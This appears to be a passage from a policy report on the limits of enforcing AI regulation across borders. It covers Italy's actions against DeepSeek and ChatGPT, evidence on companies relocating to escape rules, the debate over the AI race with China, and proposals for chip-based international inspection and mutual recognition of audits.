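Market-access rules are still weak when the provider has no local assets. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, which millions of people had downloaded within days. According to the authority's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Romano reports on the comparative law site Diritti Comparati that they removed the app from Italian stores, but registered users could still use it. The authority then ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data.

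The order was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. But exclusion is a limited threat. If a regulator can't collect a fine and can only block a service, and the provider keeps a share *k* of its business despite the block, the provider complies if and only if

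*c* ≤ *p* × (1 − *k*) × *M*.

If the provider makes €40 million in profit in Italy, faces a 50% chance of being blocked there, and would keep a quarter of that business after a block, it would spend at most €15 million on compliance. A company that gives its chatbot away may earn almost nothing in Italy, so it has little reason to spend anything. Blocking the chatbot also does not affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

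To reduce this problem, European law requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. The news agency Radiocor reported that in July 2026 the Italian authority fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000, partly for appointing its representative late. A representative gives officials someone to contact, but doesn't guarantee that there will be any money to collect.

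### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy had earlier blocked ChatGPT itself over privacy concerns, from the end of March 2023 until late April. Within weeks, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. They compared over 8,000 developers in Italy and other European countries.

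That figure came from a single measure, the chance that a developer published a software release on a given day. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, this chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a sample average of 2.4%. Their other measures of activity showed no statistically significant fall, and neither did any measure for developers without a listed organisation.

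The same economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which no longer finds a significant effect on overall output. They compared the output of more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Italian developers closed fewer issues, which are bug reports and requests for changes, but less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these developers down, but they also mention that it may simply have been a distraction. They measured experience by the age of a developer's GitHub account, a crude guide.

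The study therefore doesn't show that the ban did much economic harm. It also can't show how much harm a ban would do today, when developers give AI much larger tasks, or what effect a ban longer than a month would have.

Both versions found that people quickly tried to get around the ban. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, jumped, as did Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on the use of virtual private networks, so the number of people who succeeded is unknown. Those who reached ChatGPT this way were still using a service with OpenAI's safeguards.

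### How OpenAI's Italian fine disappeared

The ban did change the product. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that within weeks OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training, and age checks. In November 2024, the authority fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma annulled that decision in March 2026.

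The court's reason was jurisdiction, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with its main or only European base in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator. In January 2024, the Italian authority opened the proceedings that led to the fine. Three weeks later, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before then, but the court held that the authority should have transferred the case to Ireland.

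PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as evidence of a structural weakness in European enforcement. The weakness is real, but the dates don't show that OpenAI created the subsidiary to escape this case. By OpenAI's account in the judgment, it formed the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the authority's emergency order. Still, changing its legal base within the EU ended the case, which moving to another continent might not have done. The AI Act is less vulnerable to this problem because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU.

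### Evidence from factories

Environmental rules provide better evidence on whether companies move production abroad. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna 2010) studied American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Like Becker and Henderson, Hanna used the stricter rules that apply to plants in counties that fail national air quality standards. Counties pass or fail at different times, so Hanna could compare companies in the same industry that had different shares of their plants under strict rules, and follow each company as its share changed.

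Strict regulation led these companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, both relative to their foreign operations. They did not favour developing countries, which typically have weaker environmental laws. An earlier version of the paper, *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2006), put the total increase at about 0.6% of multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries.

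Hanna regards the estimate as a lower bound on the effect uniform national rules would have had, because some companies could move to a less regulated American county instead of going abroad. Keller and Levinson studied foreign investment in American states between 1977 and 1994 and found small deterrent effects in the most polluting industries, but no evidence of large or widespread ones. Together, the studies suggest that strict rules move some production but fall far short of causing a general exodus.

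The comparison with AI is inexact for two reasons. A factory that moves abroad escapes American air pollution rules even if it sells everything it makes in the United States, while an AI model sold in Europe remains subject to the AI Act even if its developer moves abroad. But a developer can send a training run to a foreign data centre much faster than a manufacturer can build a foreign factory.

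### What AI companies have done

There is little evidence that safety rules have made frontier developers move to another country. In May 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if the bloc's regulations were too strict, but the company instead set up its European base in Ireland. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but the warning, as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), was about energy supply.

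Companies have held back activities in Europe more often. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on European users' public posts under pressure from the Irish regulator. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and more protection for personal data. X, which had been using Europeans' posts to train the Grok chatbot, agreed to stop permanently after the regulator went to court. Both cases concern privacy, and they show that a pause can end with a company changing its conduct or withdrawing permanently.

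The uptake of Chinese models is easier to document than its cause. Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's app when it launched, but a cheap and capable model would have attracted users anyway. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions push users towards foreign or unsupervised services unless governments offer a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud computing. It cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said that their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people evade bans, but employers imposed these bans, and the tools could be American.

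Researchers could test whether enforcement drives this switching by comparing the use of foreign models before and after a regulator restricts a service, both in that country and in similar countries without the restriction. Downloads alone would be a poor measure of use because one company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people.

### Whether strict rules hand the lead to rivals

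Governments may also hesitate to enforce because they fear losing a technological race. At a 2025 summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and OpenAI has described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

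The physicist Steven Koonin argues more carefully in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that banks submit to supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI developer that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". He adds that democracies would comply with an international agreement more visibly than authoritarian states, so the agreement might restrain only the countries that were already more accountable. He considers slowing Western development without slowing others to be "strategic abdication" presented as precaution.

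Abiri replies that sacrificing regulation for speed makes sense only if the lead will last, safety rules slow development enough to matter, and being first adds more security than rushing takes away. Abiri doubts all three conditions.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri also argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Finally, Abiri warns that rivals soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities,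 so everyone ends up less safe if each country drops its safeguards to keep up.

The figures on the shrinking lead are weaker evidence than they seem, because they end in February 2025 and a small difference in test scores can correspond to a larger one in difficult work. If rivals do catch up within months, a lead is worth less, but a rule that causes a delay of a few months could also eliminate it.

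A safety rule shrinks a country's lead over foreign developers more if it delays research as well as releases. Suppose a country's best developer is six months ahead, and safety tests hold back each release by one month. If its researchers work on the next model during the tests, its lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there. If the tests also stop research, the developer loses another month with each model, and its lead is gone after six models. A regulator worried about foreign competition should therefore prefer tests that run alongside research, unless the research itself is dangerous.

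Security rules can even protect a lead by making it harder for a rival to steal a model and skip months of catching up. Abiri notes that a breach at OpenAI in 2023 exposed internal details of its AI development. The competitive argument is weakest against such rules and strongest against a long halt that only one country observes.

China also regulates AI. Abiri explains that its 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a proposed licence for every service but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and political controls on content. These controls aren't equivalent to frontier safety rules, but American developers that complain of regulation have Chinese competitors that are regulated too.

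Koonin and Abiri disagree more about the AI race than about inspections. Koonin would require American developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body that could demand fixes. This would be compatible with stricter treatment of a developer that hid its records. It would also slow the country only a little, because cooperative developers could keep working.

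### Shared standards and access to chips

If several countries applied the same standards, a developer would gain less by moving between them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to harmonise national rules and monitor compliance. But two countries can adopt identical rules and enforce them differently. A government may be lenient with its own leading developer, and foreign inspectors would need access to that developer's models and test records to prove it. Governments that regard those records as military secrets are unlikely to grant that access.

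Belfield would give countries a reason to accept inspection by making access to advanced chips conditional on it. A country without a certified system of oversight couldn't import them. Few companies can make these chips, which gives the exporting countries leverage. Each chip would be listed in a registry, and inspectors would check a random sample to confirm that the chips were where their owners said. Later chips could have built-in features to help confirm their location or use.

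Random checks work well on registered chips but cannot select chips that nobody registered. If a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly diverted 1,000 of them, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Gomes describes an American case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is about 5,300 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. If they performed like the H100s in the earlier cost estimate, they would need about 18 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but less than two months for one of 10²⁵.

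Koonin doubts that inspectors could recognise dangerous AI training even if they found the computers, because from outside it can look like weather forecasting. Belfield's plan depends on frontier training remaining so large and expensive that few facilities can do it, and Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed this. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations suggests that better algorithms are reducing the scale of training required. Chip controls may therefore slow the largest secret projects while missing smaller ones that are still dangerous.

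### Accepting another country's audits

Mutual recognition would let a developer pass an audit in one country and use the result in others. This would save developers money and give them a reason to accept a thorough audit. It would also encourage them to choose the most lenient auditor. If one country's auditors pass 5% of unsafe models and another's pass 30%, careless developers will go to the second.

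European data protection shows how depending on another regulator can go wrong. Italy had to leave OpenAI's case to Ireland, and by March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on privacy violations from ChatGPT's launch. A country that recognises foreign audits should therefore keep the right to repeat some of them and to reject the foreign results if its own differ. Regulators could also give each other's auditors the same test model with hidden flaws and compare how many each auditor finds. This would measure the auditors' skill, but they might try harder on a test than when auditing an important domestic company.

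For countries that don't trust each other enough for any of this, Koonin recommends narrow agreements on uses with few benefits, such as AI systems designed to develop biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. These agreements would be modeled on the screening of DNA orders, where suppliers can check a requested sequence against a list of dangerous ones. AI development has no equivalent list, so inspectors would have to look for evidence of the forbidden use, and a government could still hide that use in a military laboratory.
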